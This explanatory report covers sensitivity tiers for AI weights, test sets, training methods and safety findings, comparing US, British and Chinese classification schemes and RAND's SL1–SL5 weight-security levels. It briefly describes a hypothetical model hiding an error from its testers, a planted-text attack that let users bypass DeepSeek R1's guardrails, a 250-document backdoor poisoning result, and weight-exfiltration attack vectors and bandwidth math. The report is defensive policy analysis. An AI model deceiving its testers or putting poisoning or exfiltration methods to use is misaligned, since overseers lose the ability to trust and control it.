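# Sensitivity Tiers for AI Weights, Evaluations, Datasets and Safety Findings

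## What a sensitivity tier is and what an AI developer has to protect

A sensitivity tier is a label that an AI developer puts on something it makes or holds to set who may see it and how they must guard it. The developer chooses the tier based on how much harm disclosure would do. Governments have long labelled military and diplomatic papers on the same principle. An *artifact* is anything a developer might label, including model weights, code, training methods, test sets, datasets, reports and findings. These differ so much that a single rule for "confidential AI material" would fit few of them, as four artifacts from one imaginary developer show.

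**A weights file** holds the numbers that a model has learned in training and is, for practical purposes, the model itself. Someone who steals it gains "immediate, deployable capability", according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The thief can run the model, train it further for other purposes, and skip the research that produced it. Foreign intelligence services, criminals and rival companies all have reason to want that. Locking the file away also does harm, though probably less than theft would. Some methods for finding hidden malicious behaviour examine the weights directly, so an auditor without the file can only watch how the model behaves (Banerjee and Aarne, *AI Integrity*, 2026).

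**A private test set** is a collection of unpublished questions and answers for measuring models. A copy is worth most to the companies whose models will be tested. Even if nobody cheats on purpose, questions that reach the public web can end up in the next model's training data, and a high score then reflects memory. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) briefly mentions this kind of useful ignorance, counting the avoidance of research biases among the accepted reasons for withholding information. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good and the answer key is right.

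**A one-paragraph training trick**, such as a way to reorder the training data so that a run costs half as much, is an *algorithmic insight*. This is a technique or design know-how that materially improves AI systems and that people can pass on in code, a document or a conversation. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use the trick, and without them can do little except sell it. A well-equipped rival can apply it to every later model, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable than any single weights file. They cite an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It is much less clear whether a leak harms anyone besides the developer. The RAND team calls the wider question "highly contested" and takes no side on it, and secrecy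 slows down everyone who would have put the trick to good use.

**A report that the model deceived its testers** is an awkward case because many outsiders have a fair claim to read it. Suppose it describes how the model hid an error during a safety test and includes the prompts that brought out the behaviour. Customers and regulators want to know before they rely on the model, and other developers want to check their own models. Leaking the full report would give the prompts to people planning to misuse the model, but keeping it secret would leave others trusting a faulty system. In joint guidelines with British and American agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) lists assessments of "potentially unsafe capabilities and failure modes" among the assets to protect, but also tells developers to be clear with users about known limitations and failure modes. Both pieces of advice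 seem right, and following both probably requires two versions of the report, a full one and a redacted one with the protected passages removed.

### The inventory

A developer has to list its assets before it can label them, and off-the-shelf security standards help with this less than one might expect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed the common ones and found that they do not define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that engineers save partway through training so that they can restart after a fault. Because that copy is portable, labeling only the final weights protects rather little.

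| Kind of artifact | What it includes | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Finished models, fine-tuned versions | Checkpoints, backups |
| Code | Software for training and running models | Configuration files |
| Methods | Algorithmic insights | Chat messages, slides, what staff remember |
| Test sets | Questions, answer keys | Grading instructions |
| Datasets | Training text, user feedback | Logs of user conversations |
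| Reports and findings | Assessments of capabilities and failures | Drafts, raw transcripts |

### The four parts of a tier

A sensitivity tier is a rule with four parts: a harm test, a list of permitted readers, handling requirements, and a date or event for review. All four appear in Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified US government information, which is available on the White House's *21st Century Government* page.

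The first test is harm. Under the order, an official may classify information only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and the official can identify or describe the damage. A company that borrows this idea has to decide whose harm counts. American agencies rate their own information with *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which counts adverse effects on the organisation itself as well as on individuals. A developer that copied the NIST test could withhold the deception report because publishing it would hurt its business. The executive order forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. A company can still keep its training trick from competitors, but it should recognise that doing so protects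 revenue and should not present the label as a safety measure.

The order grants a person access if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the particular information for their work. Handling requirements cover how readers use, store, copy, send and destroy the material.

A company drawing up a scheme in a hurry is most likely to leave out the review date. The official who classifies something must set a date or event at which the label lapses. If the official can't identify an earlier date, the label lasts ten years, or up to twenty-five if the information is sensitive enough, with narrow exceptions for matters such as the identities of human sources. Ten years is far too long for most AI material; Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks. An event will often work better than a date. For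 example, a test set can lose its label when the developer retires the test, and the prompts in the deception report can lose theirs once engineers have fixed the fault and confirmed the fix.

### Four scales

Talk of "levels" in AI security is confusing because at least four scales are in circulation, and each rates a different thing.

| Scale | What it rates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity tier | An artifact | Disclosure would do serious harm |
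| Security level | A defence | RAND's SL1 to SL5, defined by the attacker that the defence should withstand |
| Clearance | A person | An engineer who has passed a background check |
| Model risk level | What a model can do | Microsoft's low, medium, high and critical |

Rating how sensitive information is comes before choosing how to defend it. In a bulletin on its standard, NIST (2004) called this rating the "starting point" for choosing security controls. The order matters because a file's protection may not match its sensitivity. A company may keep a sensitive file on a badly defended laptop or guard a trivial one with hardware keys. A developer also doesn't need to defend everything equally strongly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that aims for level 4 around its weights and level 2 around its algorithmic insights, because it expects attackers to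 go for the weights. They leave each organisation to decide which insights are sensitive. A developer can therefore use their scale to work out what it would take to keep a given attacker away from the training trick, but not whether the trick is worth that effort.

Clearance is a judgement about a person's reliability. To read something at the matching tier, a cleared person must also need that particular material.

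Model risk levels cause the most trouble, because developers publish them in the same documents as their security commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. In Microsoft's policy, a model reaches the "high" level for weapons risk if it gives an expert meaningful help with a novel chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threat. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR quotes in version 2.2, had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and covers security in a separate chapter.

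A model's risk level affects how sensitive its weights are, and most of the policies require tighter weight security as capabilities grow. But risk level doesn't determine how sensitive the developer's other artifacts are. For example, a small, harmless model may be built with a training technique that would be very valuable to a rival, and a one-page summary of a dangerous model's test results may be safe to publish.

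### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists divide information security failures into three kinds. Confidentiality fails when someone reads material without permission, integrity fails when someone improperly alters or destroys it, and availability fails when the people who should be able to use it cannot. The NIST standard rates the impact of each separately: low if the adverse effect would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. For AI, Banerjee and Aarne give weight theft as the typical threat to confidentiality, a hidden backdoor in a model as the threat to integrity, and an attack that takes a data centre offline as the threat to availability.

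Sensitivity tiers cover only confidentiality, so a developer that relies on them alone will misjudge its datasets. Tampering with text can do great damage even when anyone can download it and it needs no secrecy. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get around the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A public dataset can therefore rate low for confidentiality and high for integrity.

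### Who gets to read, and what happens to copies

*Need-to-know* means that only people who need specific material for a specific task can access it. A *compartment* is a standing subdivision of a tier, open only to people who need the material in it. Compartments limit how much one break-in can expose and how many people know the whole of something.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the point with an invented company. Dr Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on the mix of data. She asks a colleague, who pastes the entire recipe, including settings and analysis, into a chat channel that dozens of employees can see. She then downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who gets into any one of those employees' accounts, or the laptop, can now steal a recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing. Dr Chen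 had a real need to know how the data mix affects efficiency, but a colleague could have explained that in a couple of sentences.

Paraphrasing is harder to police than copying. *Derivative marking* is the practice of labelling a new document according to the labels of the material it draws on. In the US government's version, anyone who restates or summarises classified information carries the old markings forward, lists the sources, and applies the longest secrecy period among them. AI systems now do much of the summarising, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise says developers should manage AI-generated content according to its own sensitivity and that of its inputs. Weights are a harder case because releasing them may also reveal some of the methods used to train them.

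In *aggregation*, items that are harmless individually become sensitive when someone combines them. The White House order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items, but only if it reveals a connection that the individual items do not. An AI developer might publish benchmark scores in one place and response times in another, and mention its hardware at a conference. A competitor could combine these to infer a good part of a model's architecture, though a reviewer who saw only one of them would have had no grounds to object.

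Bostrom calls this danger an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguishes several forms, three of which matter here. First, specific data can be dangerous, as a pathogen's genetic sequence is, and a weights file is similar. Second, a general idea can be dangerous without any detail, as with the training trick, because a capable reader will work out the rest. Third, drawing attention to something already public can be dangerous because it saves an adversary the search. This third form limits what labels can do. An adversary who notices an effort to hide something may conclude that it is valuable, so a file name that includes the top tier gives some information away. Bostrom catalogues harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness, so his list can show that a finding is hazardous but not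 that anyone should suppress it.

### Two ways to get the label wrong

*Overclassification* means giving material a higher tier, or keeping it there longer, than the harm from disclosure warrants. *Underprotection* means giving it too low a tier or not applying the safeguards its tier requires. American law treats both as faults. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, officials face sanctions under the order for disclosing properly classified information or for classifying information improperly, and Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010.

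The two errors trade off because whoever chooses the label is guessing. Let *p* be the probability that disclosure would do serious harm, *L* the size of that harm, and *C* the loss from restricting something harmless. Restriction is worthwhile when *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If the harm would be nine times the loss, the cut-off is one in ten. A careful labeller will therefore restrict some artifacts that have nearly a nine-in-ten chance of being harmless, and most of those will look overclassified in hindsight. Raising the cut-off would restrict fewer harmless artifacts but leave more harmful ones unrestricted.

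The executive order favours openness when there is doubt. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify must not classify, and one who is unsure between two levels must choose the lower. This rule may not suit everything an AI developer has to protect. A stolen weights file cannot be recalled, whereas a label that turns out too strict is easy to lower, which is a reason for caution with weights. The rule does not work for the deception report, which can do harm if it leaks and also if it stays hidden. Much of the harm from withholding a warning of that kind comes from the delay. *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino's memo on national security and frontier AI, makes a related point about software flaws, which is that defenders need threat information quickly if they are to patch vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them.

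A developer can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other. Enforcing the labels it already has reduces underprotection without making any more documents secret. Splitting an artifact can reduce both errors. The executive order tells officials to put classified material in a separate addendum, where practicable, when it makes up only a small part of a document. A developer could do the same with the deception report by moving the working prompts to a restricted annex and letting the account of what the model did circulate freely.

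## How states sort secret information

A developer designing its own tiers will probably start from the American government's, which presidents have set mostly by executive order. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first such order in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, and later presidents have replaced it several times. Congress has legislated on nuclear information but has left most other secrets to the executive branch. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* blames this arrangement for decades of needless secrecy. The arrangement also leaves a major gap for AI, because an order covering the government's own papers gives officials no general power over what a private company discovers.

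### Three levels of damage

Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The order gives no criteria for distinguishing serious damage from ordinary damage. The Knight First Amendment Institute calls most of these decisions subjective and notes that the State Department often clears a document for release and the CIA then overrules it.

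The information must also belong to one of eight subject categories. AI would easily fit at least two: scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems.

Few people may make an original decision to classify. The power belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads, other officials the president designates, and anyone they delegate it to in writing. Holders must take training every year, including on how to avoid overclassification, and normally lose the power if they skip it. Everyone else does only derivative marking, based on marked source documents or a *classification guide*, which lists the elements of a subject that need protection, with a level and duration for each. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones,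 a ratio of more than 800 to one. The volume is still growing, and in November 2026 the Defense Department introduced a new system for handling classified information, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

This division of labour is the part most worth copying. A developer could name a few people to decide how sensitive each kind of artifact is and write a guide for engineers to consult. A mistake in the guide spreads to every document that relies on it, so people need a way to object. The order encourages people with access to challenge labels they think are wrong, protects them from retribution, and gives them an impartial review and then an appeal to an interagency panel.

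Officials may not classify information to prevent embarrassment, restrict competition, conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or delay the release of material that needs no protection. They also may not classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. Nobody can go to court to enforce the rule against classifying information when the need is in significant doubt, which weakens it.

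The lapse date on each label is backed up by automatic declassification, a useful default under which secrecy ends unless someone acts to extend it. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification at the end of their twenty-fifth year, even if nobody has reviewed them. An agency head can exempt nine kinds of information, including intelligence sources, cryptologic systems and war plans still in effect. Most exempted records open after fifty years, though an agency can seek seventy-five in extraordinary cases. The identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for longer.

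The order's rule on leaks works poorly for AI developers. Classified information stays classified after a leak, which makes sense for a government because an official who comments on a leak may confirm that it is genuine. But if a developer's private test set turns up on a public website and its label still bars most engineers from opening the file, they can't check whether the questions are in their training data. The developer needs to record the leak, retire the test and drop the label.

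### Why a company's weights fall outside the order

Officials can classify information only if the US government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. When a company trains a model with its own money, the weights meet none of these conditions. Officials therefore can't classify the weights as Top Secret, even if they believe that a theft would cause exceptionally grave damage.

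The boundary is less clear when the government buys or tests a model. A model that a company builds for an agency under contract counts as information produced for the government. If a contractor without classification authority creates something that seems to need classifying, the contractor must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has thirty days to decide. The government can also classify its own measurements of a company's model. Executive Order 14409, a June 2026 White House order on AI, directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. Most of a company's engineers could therefore lack the clearance to read the government's findings about their model, even if its weights are unclassified.

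A developer can enforce its own top tier only through its contracts, its security controls and ordinary law such as trade-secret protection. It would also do well to avoid the government's classification labels, because an engineer who has worked on defence contracts will read "Secret" on a company file as a claim about federal law.

### Legal routes to private information

States can still restrict privately created information through nuclear secrecy laws, secrecy orders on patent applications, and contract terms that a company accepts.

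**Restricted Data** is the broadest category. FAS's *Security Classification of Information* traces it to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, in which Congress extended the Manhattan Project's strict controls into peacetime. It now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or moved it to another category. Unlike most official secrets, which begin as ordinary information that someone then classifies, Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning the law protects it from the moment anyone creates it. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, point out that this includes a discovery an undergraduate makes alone. Anyone who communicates such data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that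 someone will use it to do so, risks prison, and the attorney general can ask a court to block publication in advance.

The Energy Department's regulations, set out in the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), soften the doctrine. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until the department's director of classification makes a decision. The director first checks a list of reasons that can't justify classification, then two lists of presumptions, under which detailed weapon designs are presumed secret and mathematics, physics, engineering and the rest of basic science are presumed open. The director then considers seven criteria, including how widely the information is already known, whether it would help a state or a terrorist build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt, the information is again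 not classified. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify information that a private person generated without a government contract. The decision must be in writing, and the department must announce the classification in the Federal Register.

Only one famous case has tested the law against a publisher. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland worked out how a hydrogen bomb works from interviews and public material, and the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing his article. The government conceded that the science was public but argued that bringing certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous, which is an aggregation argument. The judge granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on the doctrine.

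Zhang and Henderson think the same reasoning could apply to AI models. If users could retrieve a weapon design from openly released weights, the weights, or the part of them that encodes the design, might be Restricted Data. If the developer keeps the weights and can filter the model's outputs, perhaps only the outputs would be. They also suspect a company's public warnings about nuclear risk could help show that it had reason to expect harm. The argument is plausible, but it rests largely on a single trial court's preliminary ruling. It also applies only to nuclear content, so it would not cover a model's skill at breaking into computers or a cheaper way of training the model.

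AI developers should copy the rule in the regulations that officials may not withhold information that bears solely on public health and safety, worker safety or the physical environment. A developer's version might bar staff from restricting a finding that matters only for the safety of users. The word "solely" leaves a sizeable loophole, since a report that a model deceived its testers may also contain prompts that help an attacker, but the rule at least forces the labeller to identify the dangerous part. Developers should not copy secrecy from birth. If everything about training were secret as soon as an engineer typed it, the rule would cover trivial remarks along with valuable methods, and colleagues would have no decision to challenge.

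**Secrecy orders** come from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. When someone applies for an American patent, the patent office can show the application to the defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. It can do this even if the government has no stake in the invention, although the owner may then claim compensation. An order lasts at most a year in peacetime, and the office can renew it only if the agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy.

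Annual renewal is a good model for a developer's top tier because it puts the burden on whoever wants the secrecy to continue. The Act's trigger is much less useful, because it covers only people who file for a patent. A company that wants to hide a training trick from competitors won't file, and model weights are a poor candidate for a patent anyway. A developer that copied this trigger by reviewing sensitivity only when someone proposed to publish would miss the methods that staff share in chat and never write up.

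**Contract terms** bind only companies that agree to them. A classified contract can bring a company's staff and premises under the government's secrecy rules for the work it covers. Far more contracts involve information that is sensitive but not classified, which the government covers under a separate scheme.

### Controlled Unclassified Information

*Controlled Unclassified Information*, or CUI, is unclassified material that officials must protect, such as Social Security numbers or details of weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Agencies used to handle it under their own labels, including "sensitive but unclassified" and "for official use only". The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010) replaced these practices with one programme, which excludes classified and nuclear information. Each category must be based on a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy, so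 an official can't create one just because a document seems sensitive. CUI covers information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or holds, so a private company's own weights are outside this scheme too.

Sixteen years later, the government is still implementing the programme. On 23 June 2026, the council that writes federal procurement rules proposed a common set of CUI requirements, which would give civilian agencies' contractors duties like those defence contractors already have, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The National Law Review explains that the proposal would cover commercial contracts involving CUI and exempt only off-the-shelf products. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that contractors would have 72 hours to notify the government of a breach, up from eight hours in an earlier draft, and that the Aerospace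 Industries Association had asked for thirty days. The rule was still pending in October, when procurement lawyers expected a final version between the end of 2026 and the end of President Trump's term.

In July the Defense Department suspended the rollout of another part of the programme, its certification scheme for contractors' cybersecurity, though contractors kept their underlying obligations. In September the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises both CUI and classification, tightened its guidance. ISOO (2026) reminded agencies that they may waive CUI requirements only in three narrow situations, two concerning markings inside the agency and one concerning urgent circumstances. Every contract requiring access to CUI must now include specific instructions on matters such as marking and safeguarding (Clark Hill, *New ISOO Guidance Requires Clearer Contract Direction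 on CUI*, 2026).

These instructions respond to a familiar complaint. An industry source told Starks that many contractors don't know exactly what CUI is, despite their best efforts, and that agencies don't always mark it clearly. Under the proposed rule, an agency would have to list the CUI in a contract on a standard form, and the contractor would generally have to protect only what the form listed. AI developers could likewise include a one-page list of what is protected when they send material to an outside evaluator, so that the evaluator doesn't have to guess or treat every email as secret.

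Tying each category to an existing legal duty works for a government with thousands of statutes, but it would work less well for a developer. Hardly any law requires anyone to keep a benchmark's answer key private, so a developer that required a legal basis for each category would have no category for its test sets.

### Britain's three tiers

Until 2014 British officials chose among six markings: Top Secret, Secret, Confidential, Restricted, Protect and Unclassified. In April of that year the government cut these to Official, Secret and Top Secret, and it kept all three when it revised the policy in 2023. Everything the public sector produces is at least Official. The 2014 policy didn't require staff to mark routine Official papers, but it provided an extra marking within that tier, Official-Sensitive, for papers that fewer people should see.

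The reform is a useful warning for anyone designing a scheme with seven levels. People have to choose a label many times a day, usually in a hurry, and two tiers are worth separating only if staff handle them differently. If Restricted and Protect files go to the same people on the same system, choosing between them wastes time and makes inconsistent labelling more likely. A developer could test its own draft by listing the readers and handling rules for each tier and merging any two that match.

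An AI company would find it harder to copy the breadth of Britain's bottom tier, Official. British policy defines tiers partly by the attackers that officials expect. In the 2014 version, the expected attackers for Official were people with limited means, such as activists, journalists, competent lone hackers and most criminals, so departments could use good commercial technology for most of their work. Secret added highly capable criminal groups and some states. An AI company can't assume that foreign intelligence services will ignore its everyday systems, because an engineer's chat messages may contain an algorithmic insight worth more than most of its closely guarded files. Defining tiers by attacker also blurs the difference between how sensitive an artifact is and how strong its defences should be.

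### China's grid

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, reaches much further into private business. It applies to data handling inside the country, regardless of who owns the data, and defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which clearly includes model weights. State secrets fall under a separate law, which has its own three levels.

The Data Security Law provides for *important data*, which authorities list in catalogues and which brings duties such as regular risk assessments, and for *core data*, which concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, essential aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests. Everything else is general data. A national standard, GB/T 43697-2024, has since October 2024 given organisations a method for sorting data into these three levels. They ask whom a breach would harm and how badly,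 and then read off the answer:

| Who or what suffers | Especially serious harm | Serious harm | Ordinary harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core | Core | Important |
| Economy, social order or public interest | Core | Important | General |
| An organisation's or individual's own interests | General | General | General |

If a breach would cause several kinds of harm, the data is given the highest level that any of them warrants. The standard also tells organisations to consider what data would reveal in combination. Regulations that took effect in January 2025 require companies to identify and report their important data, and require the authorities to notify companies once they have confirmed that the data is important.

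The grid is the best thing here for a developer to copy, because it separates who is harmed from how badly. If the theft of a training trick that halves the cost of a run would ruin the company but hurt nobody else, the bottom row makes the trick general data. The company could still guard it closely for its own sake. Using the highest result also gives a firmer answer than the American preference for the lower level, and that firmness suits weights. The drawback is that a single far-fetched route to harm can push an artifact to the top level.

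The Chinese test combines damage from leaks, tampering and destruction into a single grade. A developer should not copy this, because a public training dataset that an attacker could poison might get a high grade, which would wrongly imply that it should be kept secret.

### The case for and against nuclear-style secrecy

At an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington at the end of June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most capable AI models to digital nuclear weapons. *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article that draws on AFP's coverage, reports that he justified strict controls by the risk that adversaries would steal American work and use it against the country. The restrictions he defended relied on export law rather than classification, and critics said they amounted to licensing.

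There is a reasonable case for a law modelled on Restricted Data, which would go further. It would close the gap in the executive order by giving dangerous knowledge the same protection wherever someone created it. It would also bind every developer, so that one careless company would not be free to leak a method its competitors had all kept secret. AI labs also face state threats too great for any single company to handle, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Lawmakers could draw on the Atomic Energy Act, which Mark and Scher (2025) treat in *Governing AI R&D* as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research.

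The same two authors identify what may be the greatest legal obstacle. They describe classifying AI research as a classic *prior restraint*, a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts rarely allow. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and they argue that Congress would have to authorize such controls.

There are also practical objections. Few people need nuclear weapons information for their work, whereas the mathematics behind a better training method is also useful in medicine, search and translation. Even the nuclear rules presume that mathematics and engineering are open. Restricted Data is never declassified automatically, and the Energy Department need only review its guides every five years, which is slow by the standards of AI research. Secrecy in one country also does little to stop researchers elsewhere. Antipov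 doubts that the American limits on access will help national security much, given that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had just released GLM-5.2. Morland's article also shows the limits of secrecy, since he needed no secret documents to write it. Zhang and Henderson ask whether, once ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should spend less effort restricting information and more stopping its use.

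Much of the disagreement is about what exactly would be secret. A nuclear programme protects designs by restricting knowledge, and it protects plutonium with guards, vaults and inventories. Algorithmic insights resemble the designs, but they are harder to restrict because so much ordinary research overlaps with them. Weights are closer to the plutonium, because whoever has them can use them, and a developer can guard them without forbidding anyone to publish an idea.

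The comparison has limits even for weights. Nobody can copy plutonium, and a count of what is in the vault would reveal a theft. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* observes that someone with unrestricted access can easily copy a weights file, even if it runs to terabytes. Copying leaves the original in place. The article suggests keeping the weights of an "AI Manhattan Project" in fortress-like data centres modelled on the secure rooms where American defence organisations read highly classified material. Such a project would also need new defences against attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI. A commercial model, unlike a warhead in storage, must also be continuously available to outside users.

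Strong custody doesn't require a born-secret law. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues rated ten priorities as most important. These include hardware that protects weights while a model is running, tamper-resistant modules to store the weights, and joint investment by governments and companies, but not classifying AI research. The list warrants some caution because some of the authors work for a firm that sells security services to AI labs. Gekker and colleagues also propose that governments share classified threat intelligence with the labs and help vet staff who handle sensitive capabilities. This would not give the government ownership of the companies' secrets.

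## Weights and training methods

Someone who wants to catch up with a leading AI developer can steal its model weights or learn how it trains its models. A developer can keep weights in a few very large files on a few servers, but knowledge of its training methods is spread across documents and people. RAND has studied weights and methods separately, starting with weights.

### RAND's scale for defending weights

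The SL1 to SL5 scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which is based on published evidence and interviews with more than thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report sorts hacking and spying operations into five levels of capacity and defines each security level as the protection needed against operations at the corresponding level.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
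|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some security training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee who already has access |
| SL4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure |
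| SL5 | The most capable states' top priorities | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The leading cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred level-4 operations a year but only a handful at level 5. A developer whose models interest a foreign government should therefore treat level 4 as a routine threat. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for lower security levels, saying only that an SL5 system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most level-5 operations.

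The researchers then listed 38 *attack vectors*, routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, ranging from software flaws to armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that had never become public. Experts scored how feasible each vector was for each kind of attacker. RAND generally placed the countermeasure to a vector at the lowest security level whose corresponding attacker had a realistic chance of success. Eight vectors are probably feasible for states but not for the three weaker kinds of attacker, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against any of these eight.

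At SL2 a developer keeps weights on servers and never on laptops. SL3 is the first level meant to protect against the developer's own employees, who can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and *confidential computing*, which protects data while a processor is working on it. At SL5 the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use. RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it judged SL5 unachievable for the time being. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at AI developers does not reach SL5.

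These security levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed closely only about the first two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. Outsiders can check whether a developer claiming SL4 has adopted the listed measures, but they can't be sure those measures would keep out an intelligence agency.

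### Why size protects a file but not an idea

RAND concentrated on weights partly because a thief can run a stolen model for far less than it cost to train. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas running a stolen model of that generation might cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or fragments of words. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's architecture, the design that exists before training, because an engineer can memorize an architecture and many more employees need to know it.

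RAND's 2024 interviewees disagreed especially strongly about capping the rate at which data can leave systems that hold weights. Some thought a cap would be extremely useful and cause almost no disruption, while others thought it would badly disrupt legitimate work and fail to stop theft. A calculation with invented but plausible numbers helps explain why some favored a cap.

If a developer keeps 2 terabytes of weights behind a link that hardware caps at 1 megabit per second, copying them out takes about 185 days (1.6 × 10¹³ bits at 10⁶ bits per second). Copying out a 5-kilobyte note describing a training method takes 0.04 seconds over the same link.

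Stealing the file in 185 days would require the whole link, which somebody would surely notice. A thief who used only a tenth of the link to stay hidden would need just over five years. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size first would cut the time at full speed to 46 days. The cap therefore gives the developer time to discover a theft in progress, and how much time depends on the size of the file and the quality of the monitoring.

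No practical cap does the same for the note. If the developer slowed the link a thousandfold, to 1 kilobit per second, copying out the weights would take about 500 years, but copying out the note would take 40 seconds. Anyone who had read and understood the note could also pass on its contents without using the link.

The same numbers may explain some of the disagreement over legitimate use. At one megabit per second, a connection carries roughly 20,000 words of plain text each second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Developers can therefore set a much lower bandwidth cap for a model that only their own staff use than for one they sell.

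### How methods leak

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights. They had consulted twenty specialists, ten in person at a workshop in May 2025 and ten separately, interviewed eight experts, and reviewed literature on espionage and algorithmic progress. The specialists judged whether each attack was feasible for each kind of attacker and whether countermeasures would work. The team turned the answers into five-point scores and compared them in a *gap analysis*, which showed where a draft security level was too weak or stronger than necessary.

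The specialists included eight people from security engineering and security leadership but only one listed under AI research, so the study is better evidence of how secrets get out than of how much the defences would slow research.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide insights into three groups. Some improve training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way to filter data. Others improve a model after its main training, for example by training it on people's ratings of its answers. The rest make a finished model run faster or give better answers. The second and third groups deserve more attention than their modest cost suggests, because a small team could use them to get more out of a model that anyone can download.

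How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many people need it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from a model's behaviour, not on how valuable the insight is. The attention mechanism in the *transformer*, the architecture behind modern language models, was among the most valuable insights the field has produced, but workshop participants thought something like it could leak through an overheard phone call.

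The team found 44 attack vectors, using the same nine categories as the earlier study:

| Category | Weights (2024) | Methods (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
| Misusing credentials | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | 2 |
| Getting round access controls | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 5 | 7 |
| Unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping | 3 | 9 |
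| Physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chains | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **38** | **44** |

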